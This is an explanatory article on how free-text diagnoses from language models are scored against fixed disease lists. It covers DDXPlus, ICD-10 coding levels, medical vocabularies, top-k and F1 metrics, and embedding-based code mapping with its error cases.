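# Scoring free-text diagnoses from language models against fixed disease lists

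## Why is a diagnosis written in free text hard to score?

Diagnosis benchmarks are collections of patient descriptions with known answers, which researchers use to measure how well a language model can name a disease from its symptoms. The model replies in its own words, but the correct answer is usually an entry in a fixed list of diseases, so a person or program has to decide whether the two match. This is easy when both are "influenza", harder when the model writes "flu", and harder still when it writes "influenza A pneumonia". The scorer also has to judge how wrong an incorrect answer is, because mistaking influenza for a bad cold is a smaller error than mistaking it for migraine.

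### What a benchmark contains and how it counts

Each item in a diagnosis benchmark pairs a case (the patient's age and sex, complaints, medical history and sometimes test results) with a reference diagnosis, the answer that counts as correct. If all the reference diagnoses come from one fixed list of diseases, that list is a closed label set. DDXPlus, a public benchmark of more than 1.3 million synthetic patients, has a closed label set of 49 diseases. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sampled 730 of its cases and asked 22 language models for five diagnoses on each.

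Lim and colleagues asked for five diagnoses because doctors seldom settle on a single one at the start. Doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a usually ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings. For each patient, DDXPlus gives both a single reference diagnosis and a reference differential. One of the cases Lim and colleagues describe is a 21-year-old woman who lives in crowded conditions and works at a daycare. She has a fever, a sore throat, a productive cough, a blocked nose and muscle pain. The reference diagnosis is upper respiratory tract infection (URTI), and the reference differential lists URTI, influenza, pneumonia, bronchitis and initial HIV infection. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered with influenza, URTI, sinusitis, pneumonia and bronchitis.

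The commonest score is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among a model's first k answers. URTI stands second on Claude's list, so this case is a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-5. The other four names make no difference. To grade the whole list, researchers compare it with the reference differential, using three measures:

- precision = diseases on both lists ÷ diseases on the model's list
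- recall = diseases on both lists ÷ diseases in the reference differential
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model loses precision by listing irrelevant diseases and recall by omitting relevant ones. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are high. Claude's list and the reference differential have five entries each and share four, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If the model had stopped after influenza and URTI, precision would have been 1, recall 0.4 and F1 0.57.

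When a benchmark has a reference diagnosis but no reference differential, recall on each case is either 1 or 0, and average recall is the same as top-k accuracy. A model that must give five different names can reach a precision of at most 0.2, which caps F1 at 0.33 even when the right disease is listed first. A low F1 may therefore reflect the length of the list as much as the quality of the diagnosis.

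In this form, all of these metrics are flat, meaning that a near miss gets no more credit than any other wrong answer. They also rely on someone having already worked out which names match.

### ICD-10, from chapter to subcategory

The usual way to make disease names comparable is to replace them with codes. The best-known codes come from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes for statistics on illness and death. According to the WHO's instruction manual, a statistical classification needs a limited number of mutually exclusive categories that together cover every condition. So common or important diseases get their own categories, rarer ones share a category, and anything that fits nowhere else goes into residual categories for "other" or "unspecified" conditions.

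The result is a tree with four main levels. The branch for ordinary influenza reads as follows in the NHS's *Influenza and pneumonia*, a page of the British health service's online copy of the classification:

| Level | Code | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | J00-J99 | Diseases of the respiratory system |
| Block | J09-J18 | Influenza and pneumonia |
| Category | J11 | Influenza, virus not identified |
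| Subcategory | J11.1 | Influenza with other respiratory manifestations, virus not identified |

ICD-10 has 22 chapters. Many cover a body system, while others cover a kind of condition, such as infections, tumours or injuries, wherever in the body it occurs. Each chapter contains blocks of related three-character categories. A category can have up to ten four-character subcategories, whose last character is usually 8 for "other" conditions and 9 for "unspecified" ones.

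WHO also lists inclusion terms under many of the titles, which are examples of diagnoses that belong there. Anyone who maps free text needs these terms because the titles alone can mislead. For example, few readers would guess from its title that J11.1 covers plain influenza, but its inclusion terms include "Influenza NOS" (not otherwise specified). J11.0 covers influenza with pneumonia, and category J10 has the same divisions for patients with an identified seasonal virus.

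Each condition normally gets exactly one ICD-10 code, according to BfArM, the German federal institute that publishes a German edition. A general disease that shows up in a particular organ is an exception and can have two. Tuberculous meningitis, for example, has a primary code, A17.0, among the infections and an optional second code, G01, among the diseases of the nervous system. A scoring program that keeps one code per diagnosis will usually keep A17.0 and lose the link to other meningitis cases in the nervous-system chapter.

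The United States has a more detailed version of ICD-10, called ICD-10-CM. WHO requires only three-character codes for international reporting, but American providers bill with ICD-10-CM and have to use the codes at the end of each branch. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of these billable codes at about 72,000. Both versions have the influenza code J11.1, with slightly different titles, but the US version divides J11.0 and J11.8 further by a fifth character, according to the coding organisation AAPC.

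The US version also changes every year. The set in force since October 1, 2026 added 190 codes and dropped 30, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*. WHO updates its own text less often. The edition of the manual that the Australian Digital Health Agency (2019) lists as active is seven years old.

Papers on diagnosis benchmarks do not always specify which version of ICD-10 they use. Lim and colleagues write "ICD-10" throughout, but the clinicians who checked their mapping gave "transient fatigue" the code R53.83. The WHO version has no five-character codes in that chapter, so the tree used for scoring must be the American one. The difference is small for influenza but can matter elsewhere, because an extra level at the bottom of a branch adds one more point where two diagnoses can differ.

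### UMLS, SNOMED CT and Mondo

A classification built for counting puts different diseases under one code, so a shared code doesn't show that two names mean the same disease. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) of the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) is better suited to checking this. NLM collects names from many medical vocabularies and groups those with the same meaning into one concept, which has a code called a concept unique identifier (CUI). The CUI for influenza is C0021400, and NCBI's *Influenza*, an entry in a US government database, lists "Flu" and "Grippe" as synonyms.

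NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) describes a release with about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million distinct names from 195 source vocabularies, or roughly five names per concept. Not all of the concepts are diseases, since the sources include catalogues of drugs and laboratory tests, so a program that searches all of UMLS for a diagnosis can match it to a concept that isn't a disease.

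Another vocabulary that comes up often in work on diagnosis is SNOMED CT, a terminology for clinical records. Its concepts have "is a" links to more general concepts, and one concept may have several such parents. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model* calls this structure a "polyhierarchy".

Mondo is a disease ontology, a catalogue of diseases with formally defined relations between them. In *Mondo*, Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues (2025) report merging about 100,000 entries from 21 disease resources into more than 25,000 diseases. The count has since reached 29,315, including 23,214 human diseases, according to the Monarch Initiative's *Mondo Disease Ontology*. Mondo's editors let a disease belong to more than one broader category because geneticists and clinicians have good reasons to group the same disease differently. Diabetes mellitus, for example, is both an "endocrine pancreas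 disorder" and a "glucose metabolism disease".

Influenza is both an infection and a disease of the airways. WHO had to choose one ICD-10 chapter for it and chose the respiratory one. Mondo allows a disease to have more than one parent. In the copy of its influenza record held by SAIL Databank, a British research data service, the parents are "viral respiratory tract infection" and "primary viral infectious disease".

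None of these vocabularies fully removes the ambiguity of disease names. Vasilevsky and colleagues cite "Hoffman syndrome", which two rare-disease catalogues list as an exact synonym for two different diseases. Links between vocabularies can also be wrong. The influenza records at NCBI, at SAIL Databank and in the Disease Ontology, another public catalogue, all carry the CUI C0021400 but give three different SNOMED CT numbers, perhaps because some are out of date. A program that compared diagnoses by SNOMED CT number could therefore treat these records as different diseases.

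### Three steps from an answer to a score

Scoring methods differ a good deal in their machinery, but all of them have the same work to do.

1. **Extract the disease names from the answer.** A model may write that the patient most likely has flu and that pneumonia needs ruling out. It takes a rule to decide whether pneumonia counts as an answer. Lim and colleagues avoided most of this trouble by making the models return a bare list in a fixed format.
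2. **Map the names to a common vocabulary.** Mapping, which other authors call grounding, linking or normalisation, assigns a code or concept to each name, and the reference diagnosis needs one too. Doing it by hand is slow, since the 22 models in that study produced 4,905 distinct names.
3. **Compare the result with the reference.** A flat metric checks whether the codes are identical. A hierarchical metric also gives partial credit for a wrong code that sits near the right one in the tree.

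Some methods combine the mapping and comparison steps. A language-model judge, which is a model that receives both diagnoses and decides whether they match, does both in a single answer without recording a disease code that can be checked. Exact string comparison does almost no mapping, because it treats every spelling as a separate entry in the vocabulary.

### One reference, four answers

Suppose the reference diagnosis is influenza and four models answer "flu", "influenza A pneumonia", "viral upper respiratory infection" and "migraine". The table shows how each answer scores under string comparison, matching by UMLS concept, and comparison of positions in ICD-10, where influenza has the code J11.1.

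| Answer | Same string | Same UMLS concept | ICD-10 code | Levels shared with J11.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flu | no | yes | J11.1 | 4 of 4 |
| influenza A pneumonia | no | no | J10.0 | 2 of 4 |
| viral upper respiratory infection | no | no | J06.9 | 1 of 4 |
| migraine | no | no | G43.9 | 0 of 4 |

Exact string comparison marks all four answers wrong, including the one that is plainly right. A looser rule that accepts any answer containing "influenza" still rejects "flu". It also accepts "Haemophilus influenzae pneumonia", a bacterial disease that is unrelated to the influenza virus and has its own ICD-10 category, J14.

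Concept matching correctly accepts "flu", since both names belong to C0021400, but it still treats the other three answers as equally wrong. That seems fair for migraine, but it is harsh for influenza A pneumonia, because a patient with that diagnosis does have influenza. The answer adds detail to the reference without contradicting it. The detail is a mistake in some cases, such as when the patient's lungs are clear and the model has invented a complication.

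A hierarchical comparison separates all four. J10.0 and J11.1 belong to different categories but to the same block, J09-J18. J06.9 is outside that block and shares only the respiratory chapter with them. Migraine is in the chapter on the nervous system, so it shares no level with the others. The number of points for each shared level depends on the formula, but the order looks sensible. It also fits the view of Lim and colleagues that, for a patient with influenza, a diagnosis of viral upper respiratory infection is a clinically minor error and a diagnosis of migraine is a far more significant one.

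This order depends on the codes, and two of them are debatable. J10.0 applies only if "influenza A" means an identified seasonal virus. A coder who thinks the model guessed the "A" without a test result could choose J11.0, and the same answer would then share three levels with the reference instead of two. An avian or pandemic strain would be coded under J09.

The score for "viral upper respiratory infection" is even more sensitive to wording. WHO lists *influenzal* acute upper respiratory infection under J11.1, so changing "viral" to "influenzal" raises the number of ICD-10 levels the answer shares with that code from one to all four. The score also depends on the vocabulary. In Mondo, one of influenza's two parents is "viral respiratory tract infection", which covers both the upper and lower airways. A viral upper respiratory infection would probably share that ancestor, one step above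 influenza, whereas in ICD-10 the two share only their chapter.

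## What does a fixed list of answers gain, and what does it lose?

The influenza example started with a given reference diagnosis. In a real benchmark, someone first decides which diseases can count as answers, and then a doctor, a coder or a computer program assigns one of them to each patient. Both decisions affect a model's score before any matching begins. DDXPlus illustrates this well because its makers described what they discarded as well as what they kept.

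### How DDXPlus came to have 49 diseases

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) used a knowledge base belonging to Dialogue Health Technologies, a telemedicine company. The knowledge base draws on more than 20,000 medical papers and covers 440 diseases, with estimates of how common each one is and how often it causes each symptom. *DDXPlus* kept the 49 diseases grouped under cough, sore throat and breathing problems. The group also includes anaemia, inguinal hernia and panic attacks, but not COVID-19.

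For each synthetic patient, a program drew an age and a sex from census figures for New York State, then a disease, and then a set of findings (symptoms and items of medical history). The underlying model is a product of three probabilities:

p(person, disease, findings) = p(person) × p(disease | person) × p(findings | disease, person)

Here "person" means age, sex and region (only age and sex in the last factor), and the bar means "given". The program drew most findings independently of one another. Real flu patients with a violent cough are more likely to have chest pain as well, but in DDXPlus the two are correlated only if the knowledge base links them.

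The team also narrowed the gap in frequency between common and rare diseases. They generally used a disease's rate of new cases as its probability, but raised any rate below 10% to 10% and lowered any rate above 100% to 100%. (A rate can exceed 100% because people catch some diseases more than once a year.) Without the upper limit, upper respiratory tract infection, viral pharyngitis and anaemia would have made up more than half of the dataset. The adjustment gives rare diseases enough cases to test, but overall accuracy on DDXPlus is then an average over a mix of patients that no clinic would see.

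### Where the reference differentials came from

The reference differentials come from another Dialogue product, a commercial rule-based diagnosis system that uses the same knowledge base. Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave the system all of each patient's findings at once and answered "no" to any further questions. They discarded the patient if the system had not produced a differential after 30 questions, or if its differential left out the simulated disease.

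The second rule probably makes the benchmark easier, because it keeps only patients whose differential contains the right answer. A patient can fail the rule because the system made a mistake or because the findings were too sparse to suggest the disease, and both kinds of case are likely to be hard.

The scoring is also somewhat circular, because the patients and the differentials come from the same knowledge base. A high score against the differentials therefore shows primarily that a model agrees with one company's description of these diseases. However, doctors reviewed the knowledge base, and the company tested the system on real patients, comparing its differentials with those of clinicians who had not seen the information it collected.

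The rule-based system could name any of the 440 diseases, so its differentials often included some from outside the 49. The team considered grouping these under "other" but instead deleted them and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. On average, they deleted 1.78 diseases per patient, with a combined probability of 0.10. A deletion of that size raises a probability of 0.27 to 0.30 without any new information about the patient.

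The deleted diseases were minor candidates for most patients, but the system had ranked a deleted disease first for 1.09% of patients (about 14,000) and second for 11.23%. A language model that names one of these diseases loses precision, even though the system that produced the reference also named it.

### When the two reference answers disagree

One of the published samples is a 79-year-old woman with stabbing chest pain. Her symptoms get worse with exertion and ease with rest, yet she also reports chest pain at rest, a slightly odd combination that independent sampling can produce. She smokes, has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and has had a collapsed lung before. The program drew spontaneous pneumothorax, another collapsed lung, as her disease, so that is the reference diagnosis, but her reference differential ranks it last of seven.

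| Disease | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unstable angina | 0.262 |
| Stable angina | 0.201 |
| Possible heart attack (NSTEMI or STEMI) | 0.160 |
| Gastro-oesophageal reflux disease | 0.145 |
| Pericarditis | 0.091 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.082 |
| Spontaneous pneumothorax | 0.060 |

A doctor who commented on the case for the DDXPlus team called the diagnosis rare but possible in such a patient, and said the heart would need a much more thorough review. The differential is therefore sensible, even though it ranks the true disease last.

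Suppose one model lists the first five diseases in the table and another answers only "spontaneous pneumothorax". The first answer has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.83 against the differential, but it scores zero for top-5 accuracy because it omits the reference diagnosis, the disease the patient has. The second is correct for top-1 accuracy, but its F1 is only 0.25. A doctor deciding what to rule out would probably still get more use from the first answer.

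This sample is extreme, because the simulated disease ranks first for more than 70% of patients. But the two kinds of score can also differ widely across the whole dataset. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two older diagnostic systems, neither of them a large language model, to question a patient and give a probability for each of the 49 diseases. One of them, AARLC, learned to predict the single reference diagnosis and ranked it first for 99.2% of test patients, but its F1 against the reference differentials was only 31.3%. The other, BASD, reached an F1 of 83.7% when it learned from the differentials, and its lists still included the reference diagnosis for 99.3% of patients.

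DDXPlus uses its own names for these measures. GTPA@k (ground truth pathology accuracy) is top-k accuracy, and plain GTPA counts a hit anywhere in the predicted list. DDR, DDP and DDF1 are recall, precision and F1 against the reference differential. Before computing any of them, DDXPlus removes diseases with a probability of 0.01 or less from both the predicted and reference lists.

Reproducing the scores also requires knowing whether F1 is calculated before or after averaging across patients. AARLC's average precision of 99.19% and average recall of 21.96% would combine to an F1 of 36.0%, not the published 31.3%. The team probably computed F1 for each patient and then took the mean. Two groups could therefore report F1 scores almost five points apart for the same answers.

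Long differentials also limit the scores of models that can give only a few answers. Another sample patient, a 63-year-old woman with COPD whose reference diagnosis is bronchitis, has 24 diseases in her differential, and 22 of them remain after the 0.01 cut-off. They include panic attack, Guillain-Barré syndrome and a ruptured oesophagus. A model limited to five answers can reach a recall of at most 0.23 and an F1 of at most 0.37 on this patient. The differential is long partly because Dialogue designed the rule-based system for primary and acute care, where doctors try to exclude dangerous diseases even when they are unlikely.

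### What 49 names can and can't express

The main advantage of a closed label set is that it makes scoring easy and repeatable. When a system answers by choosing among 49 names, a short program can score a million patients by counting the names that two lists share. Scoring doesn't require a doctor to read the answers or a judge model that might change between runs. Systems built years from now can be compared with AARLC and BASD in the same table.

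A fixed list helps less when a language model writes free text, because the scorer must then match each answer to a disease on the list. But the scorer still has to assign codes and synonyms to only 49 reference diseases, and a clinician can check all of them in an afternoon.

A fixed list may leave out a correct or reasonable answer. For the daycare worker with a fever, sore throat and cough, a doctor today would want to consider COVID-19, but a model that includes it among five answers loses precision because no DDXPlus differential can contain it.

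A fixed list also loses detail. "Pneumonia" covers every organism that can cause it, "anaemia" covers both iron deficiency and internal bleeding, and "pulmonary neoplasm" gives neither the type nor the stage of a lung tumour. Treatment depends on these distinctions. A model that identifies the cause of a patient's anaemia can't score higher than one that just writes "anaemia", and under a strict matching rule it may score lower.

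A single reference diagnosis also poorly suits patients with more than one condition. In the bronchitis case, the reference differential puts "Acute COPD exacerbation / infection" at 0.075, just ahead of bronchitis at 0.070. Many doctors would regard these as the same episode, in which a chest infection has worsened the patient's chronic lung disease. But a model that answers "COPD exacerbation" is counted as wrong in top-1 accuracy.

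### When the code itself is wrong

A hierarchical metric needs a code for every disease on the list, and one wrong code affects the scoring of every patient with that disease. Lim and colleagues print the code M34 for systemic lupus erythematosus, one of the 49 diseases, but M34 is the ICD-10 code for systemic sclerosis. The code for lupus is M32.

The two diseases are in the same block, so the mistake is easy to overlook. If the scoring program used the printed code, a model that correctly answered "lupus" would match the reference only at the block level, while a model that answered "systemic sclerosis" would match the full category. If the program counted only exact code matches, the correct answer would get no credit. DDXPlus supplies an ICD-10 code with each disease, so the error may have been in the dataset or been introduced later. Either way, the remedy is to check the 49 codes against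 the classification, which takes little time.

### Labels from hospitals, journals and physicians

Real medical records avoid the circularity of synthetic patients, but they have other problems. In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) combined DDXPlus with Boston hospital records from the public research database MIMIC-IV and case reports from a medical journal. They gave every diagnosis an ICD-10 code. They also recorded its source, because they don't consider all of the labels equally reliable.

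The hospital part contains 49,440 patients whom the emergency department sent home. Their label is the emergency physician's preliminary diagnosis. Another 18,906 patients were admitted, and their label is the discharge diagnosis made after a full work-up. The discharge diagnosis is more reliable, but it isn't always a fair test of the model because it may depend on a scan or biopsy done several days after the model has to answer.

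To deal with this, Chouayfati and colleagues kept an admitted patient only if at least one discharge diagnosis matched a diagnosis made in the emergency department. They acknowledge that this rule could skew the data in the model's favour. It has much the same effect as discarding patients in DDXPlus, because it removes people whose disease was not apparent at first, who might benefit most from a second opinion.

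Hospital codes are also incomplete. When the team removed visits without an ICD-10 diagnosis code, the group of discharged patients fell from 135,623 to 74,761, a loss of 45%. Some records used the previous revision, ICD-9, and the team had to convert those codes with a lookup table, which can also change a label's meaning.

A hospital record normally has several diagnosis codes, and the first may not be the only good answer. MTDiag keeps the secondary diagnoses so that a scorer can recognise an answer that misses the main diagnosis but fits another documented condition. DDXPlus has no secondary diagnoses because each patient has exactly one simulated disease.

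The MTDiag paper gives no error rate for such codes, and measuring one would require doctors to reread the original charts. The paper's reliability grades show which labels deserve more trust, but not how much more. The error rate matters when comparing models with similar scores. If 5% of the labels in a test set were wrong, a perfect diagnostician would score about 95%, and a gap of one or two points between two models near that level would mean little.

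Case reports have better-established diagnoses because their writers must justify the diagnosis in print. MTDiag takes 415 cases from such reports. But journals publish these cases because they are rare or misleading, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to performance on ordinary patients. Many are also free to read online and may be in a language model's training data.

The remaining option is to have physicians write the standard themselves, which is slow. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 2,257 cases from four sources, including DDXPlus, and had a physician review every case. For 399 cases, they also produced detailed criteria for marking the steps of the diagnosis. Two physicians wrote the criteria for each case independently, a third reviewed them and a fourth gave each one a weight. Physicians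 who wrote full differentials for a benchmark would need a similar process, because one doctor's list is only one opinion. The result would be a better standard than one company's software output, but it would cover hundreds of patients rather than a million.

### Does it help a model to see the options?

A benchmark can use its disease list only for scoring, or it can also show the model some or all of the names. Showing the names should make diagnosis easier, because the model then only has to recognize the right one. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the same model answered the same cases with and without a short list of candidate diseases.

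Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, simulated conversations between doctors and patients with 575 rare diseases. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for five diagnoses per conversation under three conditions. In the first it had no list. In the second it received up to five rare-disease candidates that GPT-4o itself had proposed in a separate step. In the third the candidates came from a smaller model that the team had trained on conversations from the same simulator. The instructions allowed GPT-4o to reject any or all of the candidates, and another GPT-4o prompt judged whether the answers matched. These are the results for the 3,403 test conversations that GPT-4o had written:

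| Candidate list | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.65% | 56.80% |
| From GPT-4o | 25.95% | 52.66% |
| From the trained model | 33.12% | 74.38% |

The trained model's list raised top-5 accuracy by almost 18 points, while GPT-4o's own list lowered it by 4. On 2,868 conversations written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the trained model's list raised accuracy by 15 points and GPT-4o's list lowered it by 1. Having candidates to choose from did not help by itself. The trained model's list helped because that model had already learned from similar cases, so its list contained information GPT-4o lacked. A fixed list of 575 names would be the same for every patient, so it would contain much less information about each patient.

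Some of the gain may also come from wording. In a second analysis, Schumacher and colleagues had the judge grade how close GPT-4o's lists came to the right disease. With the trained model's candidates, exact matches rose from 22.8% to 55.8%, while the next grade down, "extremely relevant", fell from 19.9% to 8.8%. These totals don't show how individual cases changed, but they are what one would expect if GPT-4o had often been close already and the candidates supplied the exact name the benchmark required.

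The cases were also relatively clear, because the team kept a case only if the rare-disease expert system used by the simulator ranked the intended disease first. They dropped any disease that produced fewer than 50 acceptable cases in 200 attempts, which reduced the list from 630 diseases to 575. As in DDXPlus, the filtering was most likely to remove the diseases and patients that are hardest to recognise from symptoms.

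### Why one dataset yields such different scores

Multiple choice is the most closed format. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) turned 500 DDXPlus cases into questions with 2 to 20 options, which a model answers with a letter. Five small open models scored between 54.6% and 74.0%. These scores are hard to interpret without the number of options in each question, because guessing would be right half the time with two options and 5% of the time with twenty. Liao and colleagues also warn that an option's letter and position can influence the model's choice, a source of error that free text doesn't have.

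GPT-4o's much higher score of 91.55% on 497 DDXPlus cases, from the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, comes from a different task. GPT-4o was given no list of diseases and wrote its diagnosis in free text, but it received the results of a complete reference work-up along with the patient's history. DDXPlus contains no laboratory tests or scans, so the results must have come from elsewhere, most likely from DeepSeek-V3, the language model that the team used to prepare cases. If DeepSeek-V3 was given the diagnosis when it wrote them, they may point to the answer more clearly than real test results would.

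The matching rule was generous as well. GPT-4o also acted as the judge, with instructions to accept synonyms and any answer that contained the correct diagnosis plus complications. Under this rule, "influenza A pneumonia" would probably count as correct for a patient with influenza.

In a second test on the same 497 cases, GPT-4o had to choose which examinations to order, and a simulator supplied the results. The judge and the matching rule stayed the same, but accuracy fell by almost 25 points to 66.80%, a drop unrelated to the list of diseases.

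| Set-up on DDXPlus | System | Form of answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fansi Tchango and colleagues | AARLC, trained on DDXPlus | Probabilities for 49 diseases | 99.2% |
| Qiu and colleagues, tests supplied | GPT-4o | Free text | 91.55% |
| Qiu and colleagues, model orders tests | GPT-4o | Free text | 66.80% |
| Liao and colleagues | Five small open models | One of 2 to 20 options | 54.6-74.0% |

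All four rows report how often a system's first or only answer was right on cases from the same dataset. The multiple-choice scores are below 91.55%, even though choosing from a list should be easier, which shows how much the models and the information they received matter. None of these studies tested one language model on the same DDXPlus patients both with and without the 49 names, so the table can't show how much the list alone helps.

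## How is free text mapped to an ICD-10 code?

Comparing two diagnoses in the ICD-10 tree requires a code for each. Two automatic methods can code the thousands of names that language models produce. A program can search the classification for the entry closest in meaning, or a language model can write the code from memory. Lim and colleagues used the search method, with a language model only to pick from the results.

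### From a disease name to a code

The mapping started with an index of ICD-10, which stored the title of every chapter, block and code, plus all the inclusion terms, each with its code. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large then turned each name into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so "flu" should be close to "influenza".

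When a new disease name comes in, the program computes its embedding and compares it with every embedding in the index:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The program keeps the 15 names with the highest similarity.

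GPT-4o then receives the diagnosis and the 15 candidate names, without their codes, and must return exactly one of the names. The program looks up the code for that name, so GPT-4o can't invent a code.

Lim and colleagues give the example of "chronic bronchitis", which has 15 candidates that belong to only about seven codes. Seven of the candidates map to J44, a category for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with many inclusion terms. Those seven include only five different names, because two appear both with and without a capital letter. GPT-4o would be right to choose any of three other candidates, "Chronic bronchitis NOS", "Unspecified chronic bronchitis" or "Chronic tracheobronchitis", because they all have the code J42.

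The 22 models gave 80,300 diagnoses in total, but only 4,905 distinct names. The program mapped these names to 1,507 codes. Lim and colleagues stored the results in one table and used it to score every model, so "flu" gets the same code whichever model writes it.

The shared table guarantees that identical names are treated equally. They argue that this eliminates any bias from the mapping, but models phrase diagnoses differently, and one that often uses phrases the program maps badly can still score higher or lower as a result.

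### How often the search finds the right code

To check the method, Lim and colleagues had clinicians map 101 disease names by hand. The right code was among the search's 15 candidates for 100 names (99.0%) and ranked first for 72 (71.3%). When GPT-4o chose among the candidates, a step known as reranking, it picked the right code for 94 names (93.1%).

The team also tried four other embedding models, three of them trained on biomedical text. The general-purpose model from OpenAI did best.

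| Embedding model | Right code first | In the first 5 | In the first 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 46.5% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| BioSimCSE-BioLinkBERT | 54.5% | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 58.4% | 80.2% | 93.1% |
| PubMedBERT embeddings | 64.4% | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 71.3% | 92.1% | 99.0% |

The last column shows the highest accuracy a reranker could reach, because a reranker can only choose a code that the search has found. With BioBERT, that limit is 75.3%. Qwen3 ranks the right code first less often than PubMedBERT but includes it in the top 15 slightly more often, so it might work better with a good reranker.

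The choice of reranker also mattered. With the best search, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 83.2%, GPT-4o mini 86.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87.1%. Even the weakest got 12 more names right than the search alone. Embeddings are good at finding the right group of related codes but often give nearly equal scores to codes that a doctor would keep apart. *Multimodal Dual-Encoder Retrieval for Automated ICD Coding* (2026) describes a similar system for whole hospital admissions, which adds a language model for the same reason.

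With only 101 names, the 95% confidence interval around 93.1% runs from about 86% to 97%. The true accuracy may also be a little lower than 93.1%, because the team used the same names to choose the best of five embedding models and the best of four rerankers as it did to measure the final accuracy.

### What the seven errors look like

Lim and colleagues write that all the errors were "correct at the immediate parent level", and conclude that these errors do not compromise HDF1, their hierarchical metric. Their list of errors, which has seven rows including one duplicate, doesn't support the first claim.

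| Disease name | Clinicians' code | Program's code | Lowest level shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumbar compression fracture | S32.0 | S32.000 | Subcategory S32.0 |
| Alcoholic steatohepatitis | K70.0 | K70.1 | Category K70 |
| Cervical disc herniation | M50.0 | M50.2 | Category M50 |
| Sleep disorder | G47.9 | G47 | Category G47 |
| Drug-induced acute kidney injury (listed twice) | N17.0 | N14 | Chapter only |
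| Transient fatigue | R53.83 | T67.6 | None |

The statement holds for four of the seven rows. The two codes for drug-induced kidney injury are in different blocks, one for kidney failure and the other for diseases of the kidney's tubules and surrounding tissue. For transient fatigue, the clinicians assigned a code for tiredness from the chapter on symptoms, while the program assigned "Heat fatigue, transient" from the chapter on injuries and other external causes. Lim and colleagues make a weaker claim in their appendix, and it fits the list better. They say that most of the wrong codes were either clinically related or correct at the parent level.

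In at least two rows, the program may have been right and the clinicians wrong. The clinicians coded "cervical disc herniation" as M50.0, which covers disc disorders that have damaged the spinal cord. The name doesn't imply such damage, so the program's choice, "Other cervical disc displacement", seems to fit better. They coded steatohepatitis as K70.0, alcoholic fatty liver, but steatohepatitis means the fatty liver is also inflamed, and inflammation distinguishes K70.1, alcoholic hepatitis. A second set of codes, assigned independently by other clinicians, would have shown how often experts disagree on names like these.

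### Why "none of these" should be an option

"Heat fatigue, transient" contains both words of "transient fatigue", which is probably why the search found it. The right code was missing from the candidates for one of the 101 names, possibly this one. If so, GPT-4o had no correct code to choose, and its instructions did not allow it to reject every candidate.

A forced choice makes failed searches hard to spot, because the resulting code looks just like one from a good match. If the search misses the right code for 1% of names, as it did in the test, about 50 of the 4,905 names would get a wrong code. Answers that aren't diagnoses would also get one. With a "none of these" option, the program could set both kinds of answer aside for a person to check.

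Sitaru, Nhan and colleagues (2024), in *Digitalising the past decades*, mapped 50,884 old German diagnoses from a skin clinic's photo archive to ICD-10 codes without using a language model. Their program compared spellings with a table of synonyms and scored each match from 0 to 100. Dermatologists checked 1,000 results and found 75.5% correct. They also found that 59 entries had no possible code, including one that read "follow-up photos from July 5, 2007".

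Of the 817 matches that scored 99 or 100, 81.5% were correct and only one was an entry with no possible code. Of the remaining 183, 89 were correct. A cut-off at 99 would therefore have caught nearly all the uncodable entries, but it would also have sent those 89 correct matches for review. It would still have missed some errors, such as "Atop. Ekzem" (atopic eczema), which received the code for unspecified dermatitis with a score of 100.

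In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built artificial patient records from medical exam questions. The language model Kimi 2.5 suggested a code for each of 53,746 mentions of a diagnosis. A program accepted the suggestion if the code was in the official US table and valid for billing. Otherwise, it looked for a matching description, and it was allowed to leave a diagnosis uncoded.

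| Outcome | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Suggested code accepted | 83.2% |
| Code found through an exact or similar description | 4.5% |
| Suggested code kept but flagged as unvalidated | 7.3% |
| No code | 5.0% |

The program checked only that the code existed, not that it matched the diagnosis, so the 83.2% does not measure accuracy. A systemic sclerosis code such as M34.9 would pass even if the diagnosis were lupus. The design does well to keep doubtful codes visible.

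Better instructions might also have prevented the heat fatigue error. *KREL* (2026), a system for coding clinical notes, instructs its reranker to "penalize unsupported qualifiers", meaning details in the candidate that the original text doesn't mention, such as "heat" in this case.

### Asking the model to write the code itself

Asking a language model for the code directly would be simpler, but early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the standard descriptions of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and asked for the codes. GPT-4 gave the exact code most often (33.9% of the time), followed by GPT-3.5 (18.2%), Gemini Pro (4.8%) and Llama 2 (1.5%). Of GPT-4's wrong answers, 18.5% were codes that don't exist.

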